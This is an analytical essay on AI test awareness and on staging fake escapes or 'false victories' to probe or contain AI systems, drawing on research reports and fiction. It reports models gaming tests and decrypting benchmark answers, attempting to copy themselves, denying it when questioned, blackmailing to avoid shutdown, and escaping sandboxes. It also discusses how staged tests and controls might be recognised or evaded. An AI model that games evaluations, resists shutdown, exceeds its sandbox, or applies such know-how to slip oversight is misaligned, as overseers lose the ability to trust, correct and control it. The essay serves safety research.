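Adding a hint to only some runs gives better evidence of cause. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. That sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. It made little difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without the sentence and 53% with it.

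The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Across a larger set of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it also cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, so some of its apparent honesty may come from recognising when a temptation is a test.

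A model that suspects a test may also try to work out what the test rewards. In a transcript published by OpenAI, a model has to answer ten school physics questions. Under the instructions, if it gets more than half right, its developers will not deploy it and will erase its knowledge of physics. The model changes its mind several times about whether the grader rewards right answers or deliberately wrong ones, and it searches the computer for similar tasks that might give it a clue. Its reasoning is largely about the grader, so any answers it gave would be weak evidence of how it would respond to a real threat to its knowledge.

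Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases Opus 4.6 identified which test it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. The idea of anthropic capture relies on a system doing what its watchers want when it suspects it is being watched, but this model used its suspicion to get a high score without doing the task.

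Suspicion can thus make a model look better or worse than it is, and testers need to know which has happened and by how much. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. The omission matters because the correction needed could be modest or large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests overall, and never in the 43% where its suspicion affects a choice. Its rate in the other 57% is then about 1.8%. If the two groups of tests were otherwise alike, that would be the true rate, less than double the reported one. But they probably aren't alike, because the strongest temptations tend to be the most contrived and so the easiest to recognise. The true rate in those situations could be much higher.

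Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by taking a real conversation and having the model under test write a new version of the last reply. When Li and colleagues tried this, the rest of the conversation was still in the style of the model that originally wrote it, even after they replaced the last nine messages.

Another approach is to directly alter a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Several research teams have strengthened or weakened the internal signals linked to test awareness, and found that this changed how safely the models behaved. This is stronger evidence that test awareness affects behavior than the blackmail comparison, because the researchers controlled the signals. Anthropic used the method on Claude Mythos Preview. Weakening the signals may let testers see how a less suspicious model behaves without building a perfectly realistic test, although it may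 not remove the suspicion entirely.

In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Operators would not need to deceive a model that reliably did this. But to confirm that it did, they would have to observe it when it did not suspect a test, which is becoming harder as models get better at recognising tests.

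## Making a system think it has won: the argument premise by premise

In a false victory, a company makes an AI system think it has escaped human control, so that researchers can watch what it does next. Suppose the company stages a sandbox failure for the system in the machine room. The system seems to reach the internet, copy itself to computers abroad and, over the following weeks, gain so much control that nobody could switch it off, but the company writes every reply it receives.

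A company might stage a false victory as a test, to find out what the system does once it has no reason to pretend, and then end the test. Or it might use the false victory as a prison, keeping the system convinced it has won so that it never looks for a real way out. The prison requires everything the test does and much more. The published arguments mostly concern the test.

### Why good behaviour under supervision proves little

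Watching a system in a sandbox before release can't establish that its aims are good, because a clever system with bad aims would also behave well in order to be released. Bostrom makes this argument in a passage of *Superintelligence* that *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes at length. Bostrom expected such a system to reveal itself only "when it no longer matters whether we find out", and he called this change of behaviour the treacherous turn.

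Even simulated organisms with no intelligence have evolved to behave differently when tested. Around 2001, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. The rate held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they received them, which Muehlhauser compares to playing dead.

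Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line and deleting any organism about to copy faster than its ancestors. He could do this because a fast-copying organism did no harm before he deleted it, whereas a company can't wait for a real takeover and then correct it.

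Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes, 2022) describes a related difficulty, which he calls the King Lear problem. In Shakespeare's play, Lear divides his kingdom between two daughters who flatter him, and they show their contempt once they have his power. Karnofsky worries that an AI system might also behave differently once people are no longer in charge of it, even if it was sincere while they were.

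Karnofsky compares this to Volkswagen, which programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught the company because they could test cars on real roads and understand the device that caused the difference. Neither method is readily available for AI, because giving a system a real chance to take over would be too dangerous, and researchers still understand only part of what happens inside a large model.

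The problem is real but easy to overstate. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith points out that he can be quite confident his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. People often decide whether to trust someone with power by looking at how that person behaved without it, and they are often right. The comparison with AI is limited, because people know human minds well and the friend's behavior did not come from a training process that rewarded him for seeming trustworthy.

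### What researchers have proposed

Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, described the basic idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. Developers can't give a system a real opportunity to take over, because they would be in serious trouble if it did, so they can only create "illusions or misleading appearances" of one, or a smaller real version in which the system can seize control of its own reward but not of the world. He wanted researchers to combine such experiments with methods for reading a system's thoughts. If they could show that a model was planning a takeover, he argued, rival governments would find it much easier to agree to slow down, because each could see that the other had reason to be afraid.

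Carlsmith calls the staged opportunity a "fake rogue option". He thinks making AI safe is difficult mainly because a system must refuse catastrophic opportunities the first time it meets them, and developers can't test this directly. A fake rogue option that worked on every system would remove much of that difficulty, but he doesn't expect any to work that widely and says developers shouldn't count on the method. Karnofsky mentions a version for training, in which developers simulate chances to disempower people and penalise the system for taking them.

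All three describe a false chance of winning. A false victory goes further, which is useful because a cautious system may decline a mere chance. In the invented example used earlier, a contained system stays unless it thinks its chance of getting out is above 60%. If researchers stage an escape route that it thinks has a 50% chance of working, it will stay, just as a system with no wish to leave would. If it believed it had already won, it would have no such odds to weigh. But the natural way to reach a false victory is to take a false chance, so a cautious system with bad aims may never get that far.

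As a test, the false victory depends on five premises:

1. The staging convinces the system that it has won.
2. A system that believes it has won acts on its real aims.
3. Observers can interpret what it does.
4. The staging opens no real way out.
5. The result holds for the real case, and for later systems.

### Whether the system is convinced

Carlsmith describes trying to fool an AI smarter than you as "a loser's game", because the system will recognise the false opportunity and wait for a real one. He adds that some situations, such as those that would follow from great technological progress, are much harder to stage than to recognise as fake, even when both sides are equally clever. This is a bigger problem for a false victory than for a false opportunity, which may require staging only an unlocked door, because a system that believes it has taken over expects the whole world to behave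 as if it had lost.

Being in charge of the world would be a very strange scenario, and current models already treat much less strange ones as possible tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was especially likely to remark that it was being tested when the scenario was strange.

Shulman answers that only a perfect system would always know when it could get away with something. Real systems have limited ability to judge, and developers can keep constructing new situations. Carlsmith offers two further replies. First, waiting for certainty is risky for the system, because its developers may go on training it, or may improve their defences until no real chance is left. Second, developers can measure how well a system tells fake opportunities from real ones. They could show it an apparent means of taking over and ask whether it is real, without letting the system use it. They would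 still have to assume that the system was trying its best, and that its skill with these examples carried over to real opportunities, which they can't include in the test.

Both men also suggest that researchers might one day produce the belief directly by altering the system's internal activity. Yudkowsky and Soares object that people who understood a mind that well could probably just give it good goals. This objection is less decisive against a short test, since planting one belief for an hour may take less understanding than building a whole set of goals. But nobody has shown that researchers can plant a belief as large as "I have won".

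The premise is therefore plausible for a system that sees little of the world and reasons no better than its testers. It gets steadily less plausible as systems improve, and the aims of the strongest systems matter most.

### Whether a system that has won shows its aims

Even a system that is fairly sure it has won may keep behaving well in case it is wrong, especially if its developers have encouraged it to suspect it is being tested.

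If Omohundro is right that most goals give a system reasons to protect itself and gather resources, a system with the goal of curing diseases and one with a terrible goal might spend the first months after a takeover in much the same way. Their aims would show only later, when the systems judged themselves secure enough to start using those resources. Researchers would have to keep up the staged victory until then, and every extra day would give the system more chances to notice that something is wrong.

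A deeper objection is that the system may have no settled aims to reveal. Carlsmith worries that power corrupts, and that new options expose weaknesses in values that had looked solid. Lear's daughters may have despised their father all along, or they may have become cruel once they could get away with it. A language model might also treat the scene as fiction and continue it the way such stories usually go.

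Even if power changes a system, the false victory is useful, because the company wanted to find out how the system would behave with power. Whether power revealed the system's aims or altered them hardly matters for that purpose. It matters a great deal for fixing the system, because developers can't train away a hidden aim that didn't exist before the test. The possibility of role-play is a more serious problem, because if the system is acting out a story, researchers learn neither how it would behave with power nor what they need to fix.

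### What observers can learn from it

Carlsmith notes that even if a system behaved exactly as it would in the real situation, researchers would still need to recognise that its behaviour was harmful. Sometimes this is easy. Shulman imagines a computer with no network connection and an AI trained to break into it and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, people know the AI has succeeded, even if they can't work out how.

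Bad aims don't come with an unmistakable sign, though some are nearly obvious. Carlsmith thinks the forms of misbehaviour that matter most are flagrant, such as killing people or sabotaging research, and that recognising them doesn't take subtle philosophy. A system that starts a war after its false victory is easy to judge, but one that reorganises every laboratory in the simulated world around a project nobody understands is harder, because it might be curing cancer.

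The result also has to be weighed against what researchers believed beforehand. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a system is hostile. A hostile system always acts badly if the staging fools it and always behaves well if it doesn't. A harmless system acts badly 5% of the time, perhaps because it is playing along with a story. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the staging:

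| Share of hostile systems that the staging fools | Chance the system is hostile if it behaves well | Chance the system is hostile if it acts badly |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 60% |
| 90% | 3% | 82% |

If the staging fools only 30% of hostile systems, good behaviour lowers the researchers' estimate of the chance that a system is hostile only from 20% to 16%, while bad behaviour triples it to 60%. A weak false victory can therefore warn researchers about a hostile system, but it can't show that a system is safe. The danger is that a company under pressure to release a model will treat good behaviour as proof of safety.

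### Whether the staging stays closed

Making a system think it has won invites it to behave as dangerously as it can. If it believes it has escaped and can reach real computers, it may attack them with its full ability, and the sandbox has to withstand that. Researchers also have to read what it writes, which gives it an output channel even if it doesn't know anyone is reading. The test is most informative for the most capable systems, whose full effort a company would least want to provoke.

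One published reply is to start small. Shulman's local version lets the system seize its own reward and nothing else, and researchers can try it on weaker systems first. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, another of Carlsmith's essays, suggests splitting a dangerous test into parts. To learn whether an AI could complete a five-step escape, testers can have it attempt each step separately, so that no single success lets it escape.

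That works well for measuring what a system can do. It is much less useful for learning what the system wants, because a system that has completed one step out of five has no reason to think it has won. Changes that make a false victory safer generally also make it less like a real one. Carlsmith describes a similar trade-off for imitation environments. They are safer than the real thing, but they may lack whatever feature of it matters, and a good one may be very expensive if, for example, it requires building something like a second AI laboratory.

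### From the staged case to the real one

If a system passes, the company would like to conclude that the system would behave well with real power, and that the same training will produce good behaviour in the next model.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about the first conclusion than the second. He compares giving a kind and honest person the chance to kill you and take your money with giving them the same chance after they take an untested drug that raises intelligence. A new opportunity tests existing character, but a large increase in ability may change that character in ways nobody predicted. A result is therefore most informative about the system that was tested, before any further training.

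He illustrates how evidence can carry over to new situations. Developers train an AI never to press a button that would give it more computing power, using conversations with supporters of various American football teams. They hold back a few teams from training and check that the AI also leaves the button alone with those teams' supporters. If it does, it will probably do the same when it first meets Miami Dolphins fans. This is convincing because one team's fans are much like another's, and because the example assumes the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. But a staged takeover might differ from a real one in the respect that determines what the system does.

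Researchers can erase a system's memory of a false victory by restoring it to its earlier state, but if they write about the test, later models may be trained on the report. The more often developers use the method and the more openly they discuss it, the more likely a future system is to allow for the possibility that its own victory is staged. Secrecy would slow this down, but it would also prevent anyone outside the company from checking the results.

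How developers respond to a bad result also matters. Karnofsky suggests penalising a system for taking simulated opportunities, which could teach it either not to want power or to recognise simulations. Carlsmith distinguishes between training on a test and using it only to check whether other methods have worked. Training on the test is more likely to produce a system that hides its scheming. A test used only as a check should stay informative for longer, but not for ever, because repeatedly discarding the systems that fail also favours those that hide well.

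### The nearest experiments

Apollo Research published the best-known tests of this kind in December 2024. It gave six models agent tasks with a goal stated in the instructions, and in some versions told them to pursue that goal at all costs. In one test, the model read in a memo that its developers were about to replace it with a model that didn't share its goal. It also found that it could apparently copy itself to the server where the new model was due to run. Some models tried to do this, including OpenAI's o1 in about 2% of runs. The files were fake, and no model was actually copied.

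Apollo also questioned the models after the tests. When o1 had schemed, it kept up its deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions. Some models that had appeared to copy themselves denied it when asked.

These results are dated, since every model involved is several generations old. The tests also fell well short of a false victory. Apollo gave the models their goal, so the test couldn't reveal a hidden one. The people asking questions afterwards still seemed to be in charge, so a model that had copied itself had good reason to keep hiding it. The denials are good evidence that models could conceal what they had done, but they don't show what a model would do once it had nobody left to fear.

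Researchers ran many related tests over the next two years. In Anthropic's fictional dilemmas of 2025, which included the blackmail case, models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions to avoid being shut down. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its own models' failures had shown that it needed better safety training, and it has since changed that training substantially. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo reported that training had cut the rate of covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. The trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found that this explained some of the improvement. Anthropic's 2026 experiment with tasks that could be cheated on produced a model that tended to break out of its sandbox in simulated tests, without any memo to provoke it.

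These tests show that models will sometimes act on a false opportunity, and that training can make them do so less often. None of the tests staged a victory, and the second premise, that a system will drop its pretence once it believes it has won, has not been tested experimentally.

### Keeping a system inside a false success

To contain the system, the false victory must keep fooling it for as long as it runs, not just during a test, while the company gets useful work out of it.

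The deception would be hard to maintain for long. If a system had a 1% chance each day of discovering it, the system would have a 97% chance of doing so within a year. Its daily chance would probably rise as it learned more. When it did find out, it would know that its operators had been lying to it all along, which would make staying contained look considerably worse.

The deception is even harder to maintain when the system also has to do useful work. The company wants a catalyst for a real factory, so it has to send in real chemistry and test results, all of which must fit the story the system believes. A system that thinks it rules the world also has no obvious reason to answer a chemist's questions. It might work on catalysts because it wants to, but then the company could have given it the problem without the deception. Otherwise, the operators have to disguise each task as something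 the system would choose to do after winning.

A fake success would also have to satisfy the system, and whether it could depends on what the system wants. If the system wants only a high score, the company can provide one without deceiving it, much as Redwood Research suggests. If it wants to change the world, it has a reason to check whether the world has changed. The larger its ambitions, the more the operators have to simulate, so the deception is hardest to maintain for the systems that most need containing.

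Even a few weeks of containment might be enough to extract some valuable research or give people time to build something safer, which would be a real gain in an emergency. But the company would be acting on advice from a system it believed to be hostile, about matters it couldn't fully check, and making the system think it had won wouldn't make that advice honest.

### What it costs in trust

A company that stages false victories may also want to make the kind of deals with its systems that Redwood Research and others propose, but the two plans conflict. Carlsmith observes in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that an AI accustomed to fake data and baited traps may not believe an offer of a reward for admitting to bad aims. The problem is worse if some people have made such offers without intending to honor them.

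In the earlier example of a deal, an offer worth 10 was better than a rebellion worth 1 even if the system thought the offer only 20% likely to be genuine, because the offer's expected value was still 2. If nine out of ten situations that look like this one have been staged, the offer has an expected value of only 1, and the system has no reason to prefer it to rebelling.

Threats lose their force in the same way. In *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion*, Guive proposes giving a model a reason to confess by credibly threatening to delete it, with deletion depending on its response. Guive stresses that this is not a sandbox test, so the threat must be real and the model must believe it. Carlsmith is very wary of punishing or threatening AI systems at all, for both moral and practical reasons.

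He does find some comfort in the conflict. A system too perceptive to be fooled by a false victory should also be good at recognising a sincere offer, so developers may be able to rely on honesty where deception fails. The difficult case is a system of middling ability that can be fooled and knows it. It is the best subject for a false victory and also the best partner for a deal, because it has little chance of really winning.

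*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, acknowledges the tension. It says the company cares about being honest with Claude but must balance this against other needs, including testing behaviour in artificial scenarios when real tests would be dangerous or infeasible. The company hopes at least to find ways for Claude to trust it when it counts. This leaves room for making a model falsely believe it has won, but doesn't specify how often, or in which situations, testing should take priority over honesty. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) attempts to set more definite rules, so that models can trust a company that makes them an honest offer or tells them something relevant to whether they should accept.

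Lukas Finnveden, writing for Redwood Research, thinks much of the conflict is avoidable. He thinks apparent opportunities to seize power do relatively little damage to developers' credibility because they look very different from a negotiation. Developers could even tell a system that some of what it has seen was false, without saying which parts, and keep most of the benefit. He also suggests telling some copies about the practice and letting them object.

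He worries more about experiments that put a system in all kinds of invented situations to learn how it thinks, because they could make it doubt everything. He would therefore rule out deception in certain situations, such as when people offer to pay the system for information about its aims. He would also rule it out when they give the system resources, such as free computing time, to use as it likes so that they can learn what it values.

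That rule would let a company stage an unlocked door but not a gift. A false victory in which the system takes what it wants is more like the unlocked door, because nobody has promised it anything. If the staging includes people who surrender and offer the system terms, it becomes a fake negotiation, which gives the next system that receives a real offer one more reason to refuse it.

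## How stories use the false victory

"Ship in a Bottle", a 1993 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is probably the closest well-known fiction comes to a false victory for an AI, and the plan works. Fiction as a whole is divided about the plan, but the failures that seem most relevant often come from stories about something slightly different. In the best-known stories where a staged victory fails, the captives are human. Most of the best-known fictional AI systems that break out do so without anyone staging a victory for them.

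### Deceptions that hold

The captive in "Ship in a Bottle" is Professor Moriarty, Sherlock Holmes's enemy. A starship's computer created him as a character in the holodeck, the ship's simulation room. He has become conscious and wants to leave, but nothing the holodeck creates can exist outside it. The captain, Jean-Luc Picard, promised to look for a solution and stored him in the computer. Years later an engineer accidentally wakes Moriarty, who has lost patience.

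Moriarty deceives the crew first. He appears to walk out of the holodeck, but the corridor outside and the rest of the ship that Picard and two of his officers see from then on are simulated. Picard gives his command codes to what he thinks is the ship's computer, and Moriarty uses them to take control of the real ship. One of the officers, an android called Data, notices a colleague using the wrong hand, a fault he had seen in the holodeck's characters.

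Picard then uses the same trick on Moriarty. He programs the simulated ship's own holodeck to show Moriarty yet another ship, which Moriarty takes for the real one. Moriarty gives back control in return for a shuttle and believes he is flying off to explore the galaxy with the woman he loves. The couple are actually inside a small storage device with enough memory for a lifetime of experiences.

Moriarty believes he is free, and nothing in the episode suggests that he will learn otherwise. The deception is easier to maintain because the crew want nothing more from him. They don't have to send him real news or get work back from him, so his world only has to be consistent with itself. He also wants travel and company, which a simulation can provide, and the ship's computer can apparently simulate a galaxy using almost none of its resources.

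A company that built an AI to do research could not so easily accept getting nothing back. If it put its best system in Moriarty's storage device, its investors would soon complain. In a short story in Communications of the ACM, the American president complains to the staff of Th1nk, an AI far more intelligent than its makers, that she paid for it and has received nothing in return.

At the start of *Mission: Impossible – Fallout* (2018), agents use a false victory to extract information from Nils Delbruuk, a weapons scientist who has helped terrorists seeking to set off nuclear bombs. He wakes in what looks like a hospital room, where the agents show him a television report that bombs have destroyed three holy cities. He agrees to unlock his phone if the newsreader reads his manifesto on air. The newsreader does, Delbruuk gives up the code, and the walls fall away to reveal a stage set.

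This deception is far easier than Picard's. It only has to last for minutes, and the agents need just one room and one broadcast. They also know they want the phone's unlock code from Delbruuk, so they can check at once whether the plan has worked by trying the code, without having to interpret his behaviour.

In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity is taking over the world's nuclear weapons and plans to survive the coming war in a secure data bunker in South Africa. The heroes let it come to the bunker and trap it in a storage device there. This is bait rather than a full false victory, because the Entity believes it is about to reach safety, not that it has already won. But both methods exploit an AI's expectation of success, and the heroes don't have to simulate a world because the bunker is real.

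"Sacrid's Pod", a story by Adam-Troy Castro, reverses the roles by making the AI the jailer. According to Writing Atlas's summary, the AI runs the prison cell of a girl whose parents have handed her over for religious deviance. It offers her simulations that could keep her happy for life, but she wants to leave. It tells her that more than 150 people have escaped through a weakness in the prison, and she devises an elaborate scheme to do the same. The AI lets her succeed and admits that it leaves the weakness open on purpose. She was wrong to think she had to outwit the AI, but her freedom is real, so the AI has nothing to hide afterwards.

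### A flaw in the fake

*36 Hours* (1965) takes place just before the Allied landings in Normandy. German agents drug Jefferson Pike, an American major who knows the invasion plan, and he wakes in what looks like an American military hospital. His hair is grey and he needs glasses. The staff tell him that it is 1950, that the Allies have won the war, and that he has lost six years of his memory. Walter Gerber, the German psychiatrist who designed the deception, has 36 hours to make it work before the SS tries torture. He encourages Pike to talk about the last things he remembers, supposedly to treat the amnesia, and Pike tells him where and when the landings will happen.

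Then salt stings a paper cut on Pike's finger. The Germans had changed his hair and eyesight and built a hospital, but they hadn't noticed the cut. Pike remembers getting it from a map shortly before his capture, and a paper cut doesn't stay open for six years.

Pike notices the paper cut after he has revealed the plan, although people often remember the film as proof that a small mistake can ruin a deception. The false victory would already have succeeded if it was meant only to obtain that one piece of information, but it would have failed on the second day if it was meant to keep Pike content in 1950.

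The film draws on "Beware of the Dog", a wartime story by Roald Dahl, in which a wounded British pilot wakes in a hospital supposedly in Brighton. He hears German aircraft overhead, which is odd, and a nurse complains that the water is hard, although he remembers Brighton's as soft. He drags himself to the window and sees a sign in French. Unlike Pike, he discovers the deception in time and gives his questioner only his name, rank and number.

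A closer match to the false victory is "The Chimes of Big Ben", a 1967 episode of the television series *The Prisoner*. A former British agent, known only as Number Six, is held in a seaside village by captors who want to know why he resigned. He escapes with a fellow prisoner, who tells him the village is in Lithuania, and after a long journey in a crate he arrives at his old office in London. His former superiors ask why he resigned. He has started to answer when he hears Big Ben strike and looks at his watch. A man supposedly in Poland gave him the watch, so it should be an hour ahead of London, but it shows the same time. He finds a tape recorder playing London traffic noise, opens the door and walks back into the village.

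His captors understood him well. He refused to talk in captivity but began once he thought he was free, as the plan's designers would hope. His captors might have got the whole answer if they had remembered the time difference.

### A captive who plays along

In "M. Night Shaym-Aliens!", a 2014 episode of the animated comedy *Rick and Morty*, alien swindlers put the scientist Rick Sanchez in a simulated Earth to obtain his recipe for concentrated dark matter, a powerful fuel. Rick notices early that the world is fake and escapes, but then discovers that the escape was part of another simulation. He and his son-in-law Jerry flee in a spaceship with the aliens in pursuit. To get away, Rick calls out the fuel's ingredients for Jerry to mix. The stars then disappear, showing that the ship is still inside a simulation and that the aliens now have the recipe.

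The aliens let the two men go, then celebrate. But Rick had realised that the last escape was also fake, and had given them a false recipe. When they mix it, their ship explodes.

At the most important moment, the aliens were wrong about what Rick believed. They expected him to see through the outer layers and then trust the last one because he had seen through the others. Their worst mistake, though, was mixing a large batch of explosive fuel on their own ship from a hostile prisoner's recipe. Delbruuk's captors could check his code safely, and the aliens could have tested a drop of the fuel somewhere else.

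The deception also does harm after it ends. That night Rick, drunk, holds a knife to his grandson's throat and demands to know whether the boy is a simulation.

In the television drama *Person of Interest*, an AI's agents try to break a captive, Sameen Shaw, who develops the same doubt. In the episode "6,741" (2016), she escapes, finds her friends and seems about to lead them to victory. She comes to fear that her captors are using her to find her friends' own AI, and kills herself to protect the woman she loves. Viewers then learn that the escape was a simulation, one of thousands. The agents have learned that Shaw would rather die than betray her friends, but not what they wanted to know. When she later escapes for real, she still suspects another simulation and treats real people as though they might not exist.

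### A test that leaks

The AI systems in the next group belong with the false victory, although none of them believes it has won, because their keepers deliberately let them show what they would do. In these stories, what was supposed to stay contained gets out.

*Ex Machina* (2014) is about Ava, a humanlike robot built by Nathan, the head of a technology company. Nathan invites Caleb, a young programmer, to his remote house, supposedly to judge whether Ava is conscious. In fact, Nathan wants to see whether she can use Caleb to escape. He picked Caleb for his loneliness and conscience, and he regards Ava's success in winning Caleb's help as proof of real intelligence.

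In *Ex Machina*, Ava knows she is a prisoner being tested, and she rightly believes that failing would mean the end of her. She also believes that Caleb could get her out. Nathan thinks he can prevent this because he controls the house, but by the time he explains the test to Caleb, Caleb has already changed the door controls. Ava gets out, kills Nathan with another robot's help, and leaves Caleb locked inside.

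Nathan staged very little of his test, though it is often compared to a staged escape. He gave Ava, his prisoner, a real accomplice, Caleb, who had real access to the doors. If Caleb had been an actor, or had been unable to open the doors, Nathan would have learned nearly as much about what Ava was willing to do and would have kept her contained.

James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) describes a more careful version. Scientists want to know whether people could still switch off an advanced AI that had learned to protect itself. They build an AI called Spartacus on a space station, away from Earth's networks, give it a drive to survive, and start interfering with its power. Spartacus doesn't believe it has escaped or won, and at first it doesn't understand that the people on the station are thinking beings. It treats the power cuts as a problem to solve, and gets so good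 at solving it that the experiment becomes a war in which people die. The fighting ends when Spartacus realizes that the people also have minds and want to survive.

As the scientists intended, the isolation keeps the danger on the station while they learn how bad it is. But they underestimated what the experiment would do to the people there. A false victory carries the same risk, because it works only by provoking the system's worst behavior.

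In Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights" (2008), a billionaire named Daniel Cliff evolves intelligent beings in a simulated world by killing off the less able ones over many generations. He reveals himself as their maker, so they have no false belief about where they are. He wants them to solve problems in his own world, and for that they need to learn its physics, so he gives them control of instruments there. They use the instruments to create a new universe and leave for it, with no wish to conquer his world or serve him. Cliff could have kept them in a sealed simulation forever if he had been willing to give up learning about reality from them.

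In *The Failure* (Stamper, 2023), a research firm tries isolation twice. The first time, it puts an AI in a building more than ten thousand yards from any other, with its own generator and no outside connection. One person types at a terminal while two others watch, each with a kill switch. After reading the AI's words for 187 seconds, the person at the terminal stabs the nearer watcher with a pencil. The other watcher blows up the building.

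For the second attempt, the firm moves to a remote desert and allows only one person in the room. Richard Brunson, a scientist with terminal cancer, will record what the AI says in a notebook, and a timer will kill him with carbon monoxide after 24 hours. He is sure nobody could win him over. Almost as soon as he switches the AI on, he finds that it has already controlled his body and made him take the room apart to build strange machines, though he remembers none of this. It tells him that he doesn't have cancer and that the firm's doctors faked the diagnosis to make him volunteer. Overjoyed to be alive, he drives the AI out into the desert.

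Stamper never settles whether the AI is telling the truth about the cancer. If it is, the firm's containment depended on the keeper's false belief rather than the AI's. Brunson had accepted the deadly timer because he thought he was dying anyway. Once he doubts that, he has a powerful reason to help the AI, which only has to offer him what he could have had if the firm had been honest. If the AI is lying, he still can't check, because all the doctors he has seen have links to the firm and there is nobody in the desert to ask.

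### A keeper who misreads the result

In *36 Hours*, once Pike knows that the year is really 1944, he and a nurse persuade the SS officer that he saw through the fake hospital from the start and that everything he said there was a lie. The officer accepts this easily because he has always expected the landings at Calais.

Gerber doesn't believe it. He puts the clock in Pike's room forward and tells him that the landings in Normandy have begun. Pike thinks secrecy no longer matters and confirms that Normandy was the place. Gerber had failed to keep up the pretence that it was 1950, but this simpler trick works. He sends an urgent warning, but bad weather delays the real invasion by a day. When the expected date passes without an invasion, his superiors stop listening to him.

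The test produced the right answer twice, but it failed because the people who could act on the answer had a favourite theory, and because one wrong detail discredited an otherwise correct warning.

The board in *The Failure* makes the opposite mistake. The first AI turns one employee against another, and the explosion kills them both. Olivia Portillo, who designed the AI, then calls it successful "beyond even our wildest expectations". She also counts the containment as a success because the last kill switch worked. The board approves a second attempt. Her claims are dangerous because both can be defended. The design's three safeguards did stop the AI, but only because the third happened to work.

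A false catastrophe can be as hard to interpret as a false victory. Suchow's *Book of Cron Job*, published in Nature in June 2026, retells the biblical story of Job with an AI in Job's place. The AI, Cron Job, behaves in an exemplary way, and its overseer, the Trust, is proud of it. An Adversary, whose role is to attack systems to find their faults, suggests that Cron Job is good only because the Trust has given it so much. The Trust lets him test this, provided nothing gets out.

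Cron Job then learns that its words have brought down governments, that its instructions have helped someone make a deadly pathogen, and that it has produced images nobody should see. It believes it has wrecked the world. It curses the day of its training and blames the Trust. The Trust replies with a long speech about its own power, and Cron Job repents. The Trust restores Cron Job's reputation and gives it more computing power than ever, but replaces it with a new model less than three hours later.

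The false victory is meant to answer the Adversary's question of whether the system behaves well because it is good or because of its situation. The test doesn't answer it, because Cron Job's anger could be evidence of bad aims or a reasonable response to a cruel deception. Its repentance is no better as evidence, because it has just been reminded how powerful the Trust is. Whatever the Trust has learned also applies to a model that it retires the same day. In a note on the story, Suchow describes a professor wondering what it would be like for a machine to be "tested so brutally without ever knowing why".

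A short story by Clark in *Import AI 480* is about the people who have to read such results. It is gentler than the others, and nothing escapes. A therapist machine advises humans, and a second machine checks its work. Adding more machines to check the second one produces analysis too abstract for anyone to follow. The keepers have noticed that this doesn't help them, so thousands of people study the second machine directly.

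### Reasons that belong to storytelling

Whether a fictional deception works depends mostly on whose side the audience is on. Pike, Number Six, Rick and Shaw are the heroes of their stories, and all four defeat their deceivers or at least deny them what they want. Picard and the *Mission: Impossible* agents are also heroes, but they are the ones deceiving others, and their deceptions succeed. That rule accounts for all seven cases without reference to the quality of the fakes. Picard's was by far the most ambitious and it succeeded, whereas Number Six's captors needed little more than an office and a tape recorder.

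A list of stories in which a false victory fails is very weak evidence that one would fail in reality. The list would mainly show that writers like to tell this kind of story from the prisoner's point of view, because a prisoner who slowly realises that the world is fake gives the audience something to work out. If the prisoner never realises, the audience needs another source of suspense, which in a heist story is watching the deceivers almost fail.

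Writers also need a clue that an audience can grasp in a few seconds. A paper cut works well because it is small, familiar and enough to prove the deception. Real evidence that a situation is artificial is more likely to consist of many slightly odd details, none of them conclusive. Fictional captives who spot the clue are also nearly always right, because a scene in which the hero wrongly suspects a real hospital would usually add little to the story.

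Pride is another reason. Nathan thinks he controls his house, Cliff thinks he can be a god to the beings he has bred, and Brunson thinks he is one of the cleverest people in history. Audiences enjoyed seeing such people brought down long before computers existed. The punishment is satisfying because it fits the character's faults, but in reality a designer's arrogance weakens a barrier only if it leads the designer to skip a check.

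In a story about a contained AI, the AI also usually has to get out, and the quickest way to arrange that is to give it a weak keeper. In *Unboxing Elysium* (Super AGI, 2023), a story on the forum LessWrong, a cave explorer called Nolan finds a metal door with a screen beside it. A woman on the screen says she is trapped and running out of air. When he offers to fetch help, she says instead that she is a government contractor imprisoned by the military, and offers him a million dollars. She admits to being an AI when he asks how she knows a 3,000-digit door code. When he tries to leave again, she says his family will die unless he helps.

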